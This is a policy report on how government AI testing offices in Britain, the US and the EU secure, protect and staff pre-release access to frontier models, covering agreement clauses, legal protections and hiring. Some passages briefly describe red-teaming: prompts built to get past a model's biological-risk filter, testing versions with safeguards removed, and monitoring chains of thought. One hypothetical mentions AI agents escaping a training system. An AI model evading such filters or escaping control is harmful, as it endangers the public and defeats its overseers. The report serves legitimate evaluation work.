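Cooperation often starts informally, which requires only a request and someone at the company willing to answer it. In Britain, leading developers promised access in June 2023, but none of them signed a published memorandum until February 2025. An informal arrangement becomes a problem when the official who made it leaves and her successor can't show what the company agreed to.

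Even the binding agreements are voluntary until a company signs them. A new office could reasonably start with a short public memorandum and a binding nondisclosure agreement, then add a research agreement once both sides know what they want to build.

### The clauses

The parties first need to agree on which models and subjects the agreement covers. The American memoranda of 2024 covered "major new models", in the words of NIST's announcement. Under that wording, a company could leave out a much stronger model by calling it a minor update. It is safer to cover any model clearly more capable than the last one the office examined, whether or not the company plans to sell it. The parties can list subjects such as cyber and biology and add to the list by exchange of letters.

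The parties should define the depth of access in a technical schedule that engineers can revise without renegotiating the whole agreement. "Access" may mean only querying the public product, or it may include seeing the model's raw chains of thought, training it further, or holding its weights. The schedule should also specify how many queries the office can run. At 500 queries a day, testers would need at least ten days to give a model fifty attempts at each of a hundred tasks.

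If the company provides a version with reduced safeguards, it should list the refusals and filters it has removed and those it has left in place. Otherwise testers may mistake the effect of a remaining filter for a lack of ability. In return, the company can reasonably ask that only named users have access and that they work in a secure room, since a thief would gain more from this version than from the public one.

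The agreement should set a minimum testing time in working days, counted from the day the testers' access works. If the company replaces the model during testing, the testers need time to repeat the affected tests. This period is for running existing tests. Building a new one can take months, as it did with the UK institute's Zero Energy exercise.

Some tests have to take place in classified settings, because a good question about a nuclear weapon can reveal a secret. The model then has to run on a government network or in a government-approved company facility, and the parties must agree who controls the copy of the model and who deletes it. They should also name company employees with security clearance to receive the findings, because otherwise the developer might learn that its model had failed but not why.

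The agreement should require the office to keep the developer's information confidential and the developer to keep the office's tests confidential. If a developer records the test questions and trains its next model on them, that model's score will be too high and the office will have to write a new test.

The agreement should give the company a short period before publication, perhaps ten working days, to point out trade secrets and factual errors, but no veto over the conclusions. This review also lets the testers address objections in the report itself, such as OpenAI's point that the UK institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

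The office gains more expertise from a right to retain knowledge than from a right to publish. After returning the company's documents, it should be free to keep its own tests, code and notes, and to use the general lessons when it advises on standards or laws. A strict nondisclosure agreement copied from commercial practice may require the office to destroy its tests, code and notes.

The clause on onward sharing should name the agencies and foreign institutes that may receive each kind of information, and the person who can approve other recipients. The clause on enforcement should say whether a regulator may use a disclosure against the company that made it. A total ban on such use would be hard to defend if the office found evidence of a crime. A workable compromise is to protect the disclosure itself but not facts that an investigator finds independently, with exceptions for crimes and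 immediate danger to life.

Finally, the termination clause should require notice, perhaps ninety days, so that a new minister or chief executive cannot end the arrangement immediately. It should also let the office finish any test it has started. The duty of secrecy and the right to retain knowledge should both continue after termination.

### The American agreements of May 2026

The public record of the US centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI contains little detail compared with these clauses. CAISI announced the agreements but did not publish them. It said they provided for research and for evaluation before and after release, and allowed testing in classified environments. It also expected them to encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear view of international competition in AI.

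Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to the announcement, which suggests the practice is customary more than required, though individual agreements may be stricter. CAISI gave no minimum testing time and did not say whether a developer may withhold a model. It also did not say who may publish results, whether regulators or allied governments may see them, or how an agreement ends. The legal form is also unclear, because Jackson reported that the 2024 documents were non-binding memoranda, but CAISI called the new ones only "agreements".

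In 2024 the US centre planned to work closely with the UK institute to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements. The 2026 announcement contains no mention of Britain, and CAISI said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The next administration could renegotiate them again to fit its own priorities.

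Companies sometimes reveal more than the government does. Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that its work with the two governments included testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the testing would examine unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse the models and ways they fail. The parties also planned to develop shared datasets and workflows. If the agreement lets an office keep these, it could use them with later models.

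### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Four weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It was narrower than a version he had planned to sign in May. He postponed that signing, reportedly after several technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

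The order's central term is "covered frontier model". Section 3 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold for designating a model as covered. The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

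Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this leaves the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST's director is consulted on the design of the process, but the order does not list him among those the NSA must consult on the designation. The order does not mention the US centre. Much of the practical experience of judging these models may therefore build up inside the NSA, where few civilian officials can learn from it.

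Because the threshold is secret, American developers also have to ask the government whether a model qualifies. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk tiers, so developers there can check for themselves. Some secrecy is justified, since a published cyber test would show attackers what officials worry about and let companies train for it. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model would not qualify on the ground that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

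The order gave officials sixty days to design a voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, and can then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".

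The thirty days therefore run up to the partner release, not the public launch. If a company plans to release a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 12 April, the government could have it from 30 January, just over ten weeks before the public. But the order sets thirty days as a maximum and gives no minimum, so access from 26 February would also fit the wording. Even the full thirty days is only long enough to run existing tests and repeat a few of them. An office that has to build a new test needs to hear about the model much earlier.

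Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not specify who decides if a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

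Under the order, government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on the use and disclosure of what officials learn. The order covers the right subjects but does not define the standards. Under section 5, it also creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order and would have to rely on its own agreement or on other law.

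Section 3 ends by prohibiting its use to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This keeps officials from turning the thirty days into a condition of release. The prohibition does not bind Congress, and a later president could replace the order.

### Britain's published memoranda

Britain has published more than the United States. The UK institute's parent department, DSIT, has released the full text of memoranda with three frontier developers. Each memorandum deals mainly with economic growth and public services and includes a short passage on advanced AI.

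The first agreement was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic is a useful comparison.

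| Agreement | What the developer offers on advanced AI | Length | Effect on purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with the institute on capabilities and security risks | None stated | Does not prejudice later decisions |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | None stated | Does not prejudice later decisions |
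| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority technical access to frontier models; information on capabilities and their effects | 36 months | Neither advantage nor disadvantage |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges with safety institutes | None stated | No preference in purchasing, grants or regulation |

None of these is legally binding. The Google DeepMind memorandum is the most useful to testers because it includes access to models and lists topics for regular exchange, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. But it does not define "priority", so an office could have priority over other outside testers and still receive a model only two days before launch. The three British texts also set no minimum testing time and no rules on publication or onward sharing. The parties may well have settled such terms in unpublished documents.

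Google DeepMind also signed a separate research memorandum with the institute. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes joint publications and access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas. The company had let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023, two years before the broader agreement.

The published memoranda also combine model access with sales to government. In the Google DeepMind memorandum, the company offers the institute its models and explores a version of Gemini for government departments. The promise that signing will neither help nor harm the company in later purchasing is sensible, and Australia's wording goes further by covering grants and regulatory decisions. Separate documents for access and sales would be better, because testers could then end or renegotiate access without disrupting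 a commercial discussion elsewhere in the department.

### Keeping volunteered secrets

An agency can promise only as much secrecy as the law allows. In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company does not have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Commercial or financial information qualifies if the owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court left open whether information given without such an assurance would also qualify, so the agreement should include one.

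This exemption fits a developer's computing figures or training plans well, but it fits the government's own test results less well because officials produced them rather than obtaining them from the company. A cooperative research agreement partly fills that gap by protecting joint results for five years. The exemption does not let an agency withhold records from Congress. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal employees who disclose companies' secrets without legal authority.

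In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that a public body received in confidence, if someone could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Another exemption covers commercial interests, but officials have to weigh it against the public interest. A careful description of what the company supplied in confidence, and why, therefore helps in Britain as well as in the United States.

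The United States offers stronger protection for a narrower class of material through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which Congress created in 2002. A company sends information about the security of critical infrastructure to the cybersecurity agency, with a written request for protection. If the programme accepts the submission, federal and state freedom-of-information laws no longer apply to it. Regulators can't use it to regulate the company, and litigants can't use it directly in a civil case if the company acted in good faith. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

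The programme would suit a report that a model had found a flaw in water companies' control systems. It would be a poor fit for a forecast of a model's biological capability, or for a training plan sent to the US centre, which belongs to a different department. A developer may therefore need to send different parts of one disclosure through different channels.

The third American protection is in danger of expiring. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can share signs of cyberattacks and defensive techniques with the government and each other. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the law shields sharing between companies from antitrust liability and exempts the shared information from freedom-of-information laws. Companies keep their trade-secret protection, and federal agencies may use what they receive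 only for cybersecurity. The law might cover a technique for defeating a model's filters, but almost certainly not information about a company's planned computing power.

Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse in October 2025 and again in early 2026. It renewed the law retroactively that February (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A further stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still gave that date on 23 November.

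The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned that the bill faces an uncertain future in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, has also held up a long-term renewal.

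Another lapse of the 2015 law would affect Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump's June order created. Industry associations said the administration itself considers the project dependent on the law, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). An AI office can set its own limits on how it will use cyber information, and those would survive a lapse, but it can't create its own exemption from antitrust or freedom-of-information law.

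### Sharing among companies, and why lawyers hesitate

The members of the Frontier Model Forum faced some of the same legal problems when they agreed to share information with each other in March 2025. The Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, says the Forum spent a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. The agreement covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

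Only member companies of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information shared through it, and they may use it only for nine safety and security purposes, which include designing evaluations and planning for incidents. In May 2026 the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A government office could also list permitted uses in its agreement. A company's lawyers can approve such a list more easily than a general promise of confidentiality, and an office that wants to keep what it learns can include "designing later evaluations" and "advising on standards".

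The Forum reported promising first-year results, including concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies, but gave no examples that an outsider could check. It was still exploring how to share suitable information with governments.

In the same brief, the Forum argued that companies share less when the law is unclear, or when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It separated information sharing, which is continuous and two-way, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a specific event. If joining a sharing arrangement can trigger a reporting duty, companies will limit what they say. An industry body has an interest in narrow reporting duties, but the legal problem is real. A company lawyer who can't tell whether a phone call to a testing office counts as formal notice of an incident will probably advise against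 making it. The agreement should therefore state that a disclosure under it neither counts as a formal incident report nor replaces one the law requires.

### The aviation model

American aviation has dealt with this fear of punishment for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

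The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, began work in 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of the report, and removes identifying details from its own record. It sends alerts about urgent hazards to those who can fix them and puts many of the anonymous accounts in a public database.

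Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot sent a report within ten days. The event must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years. These limits leave the FAA with its powers in serious cases, while the immunity still gives pilots a reason to report.

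Several parts of the aviation reporting system would work for AI developers. A body without enforcement powers, such as the UK institute or the US centre, could receive reports of near misses. The ten-day limit encourages early reports, and the exceptions keep a company from using a report as cover for a crime. Aviation workers also receive alerts and lessons drawn from their reports, and developers would want the same from a government office.

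Anonymity would be much harder to preserve than it is in NASA's scheme. Tens of thousands of people send reports to NASA each year, so a report of a plane at the wrong altitude could have come from almost anyone. If five AI companies take part and one reports that a swarm of agents escaped from a particular kind of training system, the other four will probably guess which company it was. The office can remove names before it passes on a lesson, but it should not promise the company that nobody will work out where the lesson came from.

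Immunity also matters less to AI developers. A pilot fears losing a licence that the FAA controls, whereas American developers need no federal licence to release a model. They have more reason to fear lawsuits, bad publicity and competitors, and a regulator's promise can't remove those threats. An individual researcher who reports a problem also has to worry about her employer. Removing names, as NASA does, would protect her very little if only six people knew about the problem.

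House Republicans proposed a different design in November 2026. The ROOT CAUSE Act, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. It would examine major incidents after they happened, so it would not replace a channel for near misses.

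### Passing information to other governments

Confidentiality is harder to keep when an office wants to share what it knows with an ally. The American and British institutes agreed early on to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, as the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. In May 2026 Britain signed a similar memorandum with Australia, whose institute was still being set up. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the memorandum covers joint research and sharing information on emerging capabilities, risks and good testing practice.

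Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests how to decide what should go to the wider international network of institutes. She starts with information that would be useful to share, then asks whether it could contain a company's sensitive or proprietary material and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked.

She would by default share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident and lessons about running an institute, because they pass both tests. Capability forecasts, detailed test methods and evaluation results need case-by-case decisions, even after the model's release. By default, she would withhold pre-release results, access to unreleased models, proprietary details such as weights, and reports of cyber incidents at the companies, though some of these might still go to a single trusted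 ally.

Thurnherr calls the framework provisional, and it leaves the hardest cases to judgement. For example, a detailed method for drawing out a dangerous capability is what a new institute most needs to learn testing, but it would also help an attacker. Still, much of what falls in her default category builds expertise without revealing anyone's secrets. A British office could give its Australian counterpart testing software and a frank account of its early mistakes without asking a developer's permission.

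For the other categories, the agreement with the developer should list the foreign institutes that may receive each kind of information and forbid them to pass it on without consent. It also needs an exception for emergencies. If testers find that an unreleased model can break into a type of hospital system used in several countries, they should be able to warn those countries at once and send the company's technical details later, if at all.

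No clause can fully protect such sharing from politics. A government can intervene before a company discloses anything, as the Trump administration did when it briefly asked developers to keep new models from the UK institute. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute and the US centre jointly tested one, the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. They could publish that comparison without a disclosure agreement with Kimi K3's developer.

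## Staffing and equipping the office that receives the information

An agreement gives an office the right to receive material, but the office still needs staff to test it, question it and keep it safe. Suppose a developer sends a safety case for an unreleased model. The developer concedes that the model contains enough information to help someone grow a dangerous virus, but argues that a filter would stop it from giving that help. The file also contains test results, the code that produced them and several thousand chains of thought.

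### Who works on a disclosure

Machine-learning engineers rerun the developer's tests to check the scores, then give the model more attempts, better tools and prompts designed to get past the filter. Research scientists decide which experiments are worth running and look for weak steps in the developer's argument. The UK's AI Security Institute divides the work similarly. According to its 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, engineers build the systems that experiments run on, while scientists design the experiments, write up the evidence and "poke holes in safety claims". A recruit might review a developer's safety case before the company decides whether to deploy the model, or use chains of thought from several companies' models to compare how easy they are to monitor. A developer would struggle to make that comparison alone because it normally sees only its own models'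 raw chains of thought.

A virologist reads the model's answers and judges whether they would save a capable student a week or a year. The office also needs a chemist, because a virologist is no better than an engineer at spotting an unworkable synthesis. Cyber specialists have less to do with this file, though one of them should check whether a customer could switch the filter off. They spend most of their time building imitation networks for models to attack and checking whether software flaws described in a model's output are real.

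Security staff decide who may open a disclosed file and on which machine, and they keep the log that an investigator would need after a leak. They have to be in place early because a careful developer will want to inspect the security arrangements before it sends anything. Lawyers check whether a virologist may show a developer's transcripts to a colleague at a defence laboratory. They also answer freedom-of-information requests and write the conflict-of-interest rules.

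A relationship manager handles the office's dealings with one developer. She tracks what the company has promised, what it has sent and what is overdue, and she collects the evaluators' questions so that the company isn't asked the same one repeatedly. She should have no say over the findings, because her need for the company's goodwill could bias her. A deputy should join her calls so that someone else already knows the company's staff if she leaves. A very small office can't afford a manager for every developer, but one person can handle two or three until the work grows.

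### Computers, rooms and clearances

When evaluators test a closed model, it usually runs on the developer's servers, and someone has to pay for the computing. At 50 dollars an attempt, about the cost of the attack on the UK institute's Zero Energy network, fifty attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost 250,000 dollars for one model and 5 million for twenty. The real bill could be far smaller, because most tasks are much shorter than that five-hour attack and a developer may waive the charge. But an office that saves money by running fewer attempts gets worse results. The UK institute warned in a briefing that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities, and that readers should always consider how much computing power the testers used, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

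Developers sometimes offer computing. A new British biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. That is about three times the UK institute's annual budget. Credits are useful for research, but if a testing office relied on them, a review that was awkward for the company could end early because the company had not renewed them. The company could also see the test questions on its servers, unless the agreement forbids it to look.

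The office also needs some chips of its own to run openly available models whose inner workings its staff can study. The UK institute's advert lists experience with models of about 100 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, as useful for engineers. At two bytes a parameter, such a model fills 200 gigabytes of memory, so the office needs at least three chips with 80 gigabytes each just to load it, and many more to train it further.

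Testing software is the cheapest item because the UK institute's platform, Inspect, is free and open source. Inspect runs tests and records the results. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) called it an international reference point for AI evaluations. A new office can install Inspect quickly but still has to write good test questions.

To test a version of a model with reduced safeguards, the office needs a locked room with computers that can connect only to that model. For questions that contain state secrets, it needs a classified network with chips attached, or time in a government-approved company facility. It also needs staff who can pass security vetting. On its careers page, the AI Security Institute says that two common levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and that the highest usually requires ten or more. The institute can hire people of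 almost any nationality for technical posts and can sponsor their visas. However, a researcher who moves from Toronto to London may have to wait two years before she can work on some classified tests, so the office needs enough unclassified work for her and enough long-standing residents to run those tests.

### The British, American and European offices

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a third case. Its safety unit gained legal powers over developers in August 2026, but it needs much the same skills as the two offices that rely on voluntary disclosure.

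| | UK institute | US centre | EU safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money a year | About £66 million | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million with a loan | Not stated |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Under a third of the UK institute's | 35 to 40, in an AI Office of about 145 |
| Technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | Ordinary federal scale stops a little under $200,000 | EU civil service scale |
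| Most recently reported head | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Arvind Raman, acting | Matthieu Delescluse |

AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the US centre's allocation at 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Congress gave the centre the same sum in fiscal 2026 as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, gives the UK institute's budget as about £66 million a year. At an assumed 1.30 dollars to the pound, that is about 86 million dollars, which makes the US allocation between one-eighth and one-ninth of the UK budget.

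Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller ratio, "almost six times". The difference probably comes from a 10-million-dollar loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. The centre is spending the loan over two years. Adding half of it to this year's appropriation makes 15 million dollars, and 86 divided by 15 is 5.7. Both ratios are right, but the one-eighth figure is the better guide to how many permanent staff the centre can hire, because their salaries continue after the loan runs out. Haley Stevens, a Democratic member of Congress, made a similar complaint when the fund first helped the centre in 2024, calling for consistent appropriations, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Congress had turned down a request for another 10 million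 dollars and had cut the budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, by nearly 12%.

The gap may soon widen. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that Britain's October Budget gave the institute an additional £120 million. If the government spreads this over four years, the institute will get another £30 million a year, nearly half its present budget. It will also have new competitors for people with much the same skills. The same Budget provides £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

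The House science committee has approved a bill that would give the US centre permanent legal standing and 20 million dollars a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, told a hearing in July that the centre needed closer to 100 million. According to Transformer, the bill provides only 20 million because the House's spending committee set a ceiling.

Headcounts are harder to compare than budgets. The official British figure is over 100 technical staff. Transformer wrote that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre, but didn't specify whether it was counting only technical staff or everyone. If it counted only technical staff at both, the US centre has about thirty.

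Press counts of the European safety unit's staff differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, reported 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described "an additional 38 people", but these are probably the same unit rather than a second intake, since the unit was already two years old. By October it had about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Times also found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

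Although the Commission has the legal power to demand a model, the unit that would test it struggled to recruit from the start. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, managed it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames slow hiring largely on rigid EU salaries that can't compete with the industry's. In September eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

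### Ways into government

The UK institute competes with industry salaries mainly by paying its technical staff a "technical allowance" on top of an ordinary civil service base salary, outside the standard pay framework for government technologists. At the top level, where total pay is £145,000, the allowance makes up slightly more than half. The institute expected to fill the posts in its 2026 advert at £85,000 to £95,000, one level above the bottom of its hiring band, though exceptional candidates might start higher. The Alan Turing Institute, a partner organisation and Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a related post in its Offensive Security Unit at far less, £45,505 to £51,465.

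The allowance lets a government pay scarce specialists more without raising every salary in the department, and the recruits remain ordinary employees who can stay for years. But the employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone. At the top level it comes to about £21,000 a year, half of what it would be if the rate applied to full pay. Colleagues from other professions who work on the same reviews may resent earning much less. An allowance of this size also can't match the industry's best packages, so it mainly reduces the pay cut for people who want to do public work anyway.

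American officials put more hope in short-term appointments. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that the centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty". A fixed term appeals to people who would never accept a career in government, and it brings in fresh knowledge of how companies train models. But the office must constantly replace staff. In a hypothetical team of 24 evaluators on two-year terms, twelve leave each year. If every newcomer needs three months for vetting and training, the office loses 36 months of work a year, equal to three full-time evaluators. It can reduce the loss by keeping a permanent employee in charge of each subject and by having evaluators write down how their tests work before their last month.

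The US Tech Force applies the same idea across the federal government. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025 to place technologists, mostly early in their careers, in federal agencies for about two years. It could supply good software engineers for a testing office, but it is less likely to supply people who have led the training of a frontier model. Technology companies that support the programme are also obvious employers for its graduates.

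In a secondment, an employer lends out a member of staff, keeps the person's job open and often pays part of the salary. The UK institute takes people on secondments and consulting contracts, and DSIT brings in outside specialists through an Expert Exchange Programme. A secondee from a developer would know how the company runs its evaluations, but would also return to it with whatever she had learned about its rivals and the government's tests. Governments can use such people to teach or to build general tools, but should keep them away from other companies' disclosures. Officials sent to work at a developer for a few months may come back sharing its assumptions.

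Academics on loan to the office avoid the most direct commercial conflict of interest. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, American agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations for up to two years, and extend the loan for up to two more. Academics are especially useful for biology and chemistry, where the office may need a particular specialist for only part of the year. However, they depend on publishing, which confidentiality agreements restrict. Some of their research grants also come from AI companies, so an office should ask about those grants before giving anyone access.

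Hiring procedures matter as well as contracts. For technical posts, the UK institute uses interviews and practical assessments such as take-home coding tests, and it doesn't insist on the rigid answer formats common in civil service interviews. Those formats may screen out candidates who can find errors in a developer's evaluation code but struggle to describe a time they showed leadership.

### Collin Burns and the conflict of interest

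The people who understand frontier models best have usually worked for the companies that build them. One of them, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the directorship of the US centre after four days in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that he had moved across the country for the job and given up his equity in Anthropic.

Unnamed officials explained to the Washington Post that White House staff were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* summarises the same Post report slightly differently, saying that the White House demanded his resignation after realising he had worked for Anthropic. If officials learned this only after the appointment,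 they had failed to carry out a basic check.

A former employee of a developer can have both financial and personal ties to it. The financial ties are easy to deal with, and Burns had done so by giving up the equity. Friendships, shared beliefs and hopes of going back are harder. The usual remedy is recusal, meaning that the official takes no part in decisions about the former employer. Recusing an evaluator disrupts the office little, since she can test another company's models for a year or two. Recusing the director disrupts it much more. If five developers each submitted four models a year, a director recused from both OpenAI and Anthropic would miss eight of the twenty reviews, including some of the most important. A deputy would need full authority over those eight.

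There was therefore a reasonable objection to appointing Burns, since conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop the office from favouring a company. But the White House reportedly had a different concern. Its quarrel with Anthropic gave it a reason to distrust anyone connected with that company. An office can guard against this kind of distrust in hiring by publishing its rules before it recruits and applying them equally to former employees of every developer. The rules should also cover departures. Someone on a fixed term who starts talking to a company about a job should declare it the same day and stop taking part in that company's reviews.

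A complete ban on former company researchers would be simpler but would exclude much of the field. The UK institute employs alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the US centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Burns's removal may have done more lasting harm to recruitment than to the centre's daily work, because the next researcher with valuable equity will ask what happens if the White House reverses the appointment in the first week.

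His successor, Chris Fall, had no such ties. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to the Financial Express. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run NIST. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

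Fall's background suggests one workable arrangement, in which an experienced public science manager runs the office and a former company researcher leads the technical work, with recusals where necessary. This depends on the manager staying longer than three months, but the manager could defend the office within government, and the office wouldn't lose both its contacts and its expertise if one person left.

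Britain's institute has also changed leaders, with less disruption. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, and by November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell were directors. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's careers page also lists a former chief scientist and a former research director. An office this size can probably absorb the loss of senior people if the staff below them stay.

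### How many evaluators an office needs

A rough calculation shows how quickly staffing needs grow. Suppose the office tests each model in four areas, such as cyber, biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour, with three evaluators in each area for 20 working days. Each model would then take 240 person-days to test. These inputs are all assumptions, which a government should replace with its own.

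4 areas × 3 evaluators × 20 days = 240 person-days a model

240 person-days × 20 models a year = 4,800 person-days a year

4,800 person-days ÷ 200 working days a person = 24 evaluators

Twenty models a year is high by past standards. The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by July 2026, according to DSIT's annual report, or about a dozen a year since it opened in November 2023. At twelve models a year, the same calculation gives 14 to 15 evaluators. But five developers that each release or internally deploy four significant models a year would produce twenty, and the companies' pace has been increasing.

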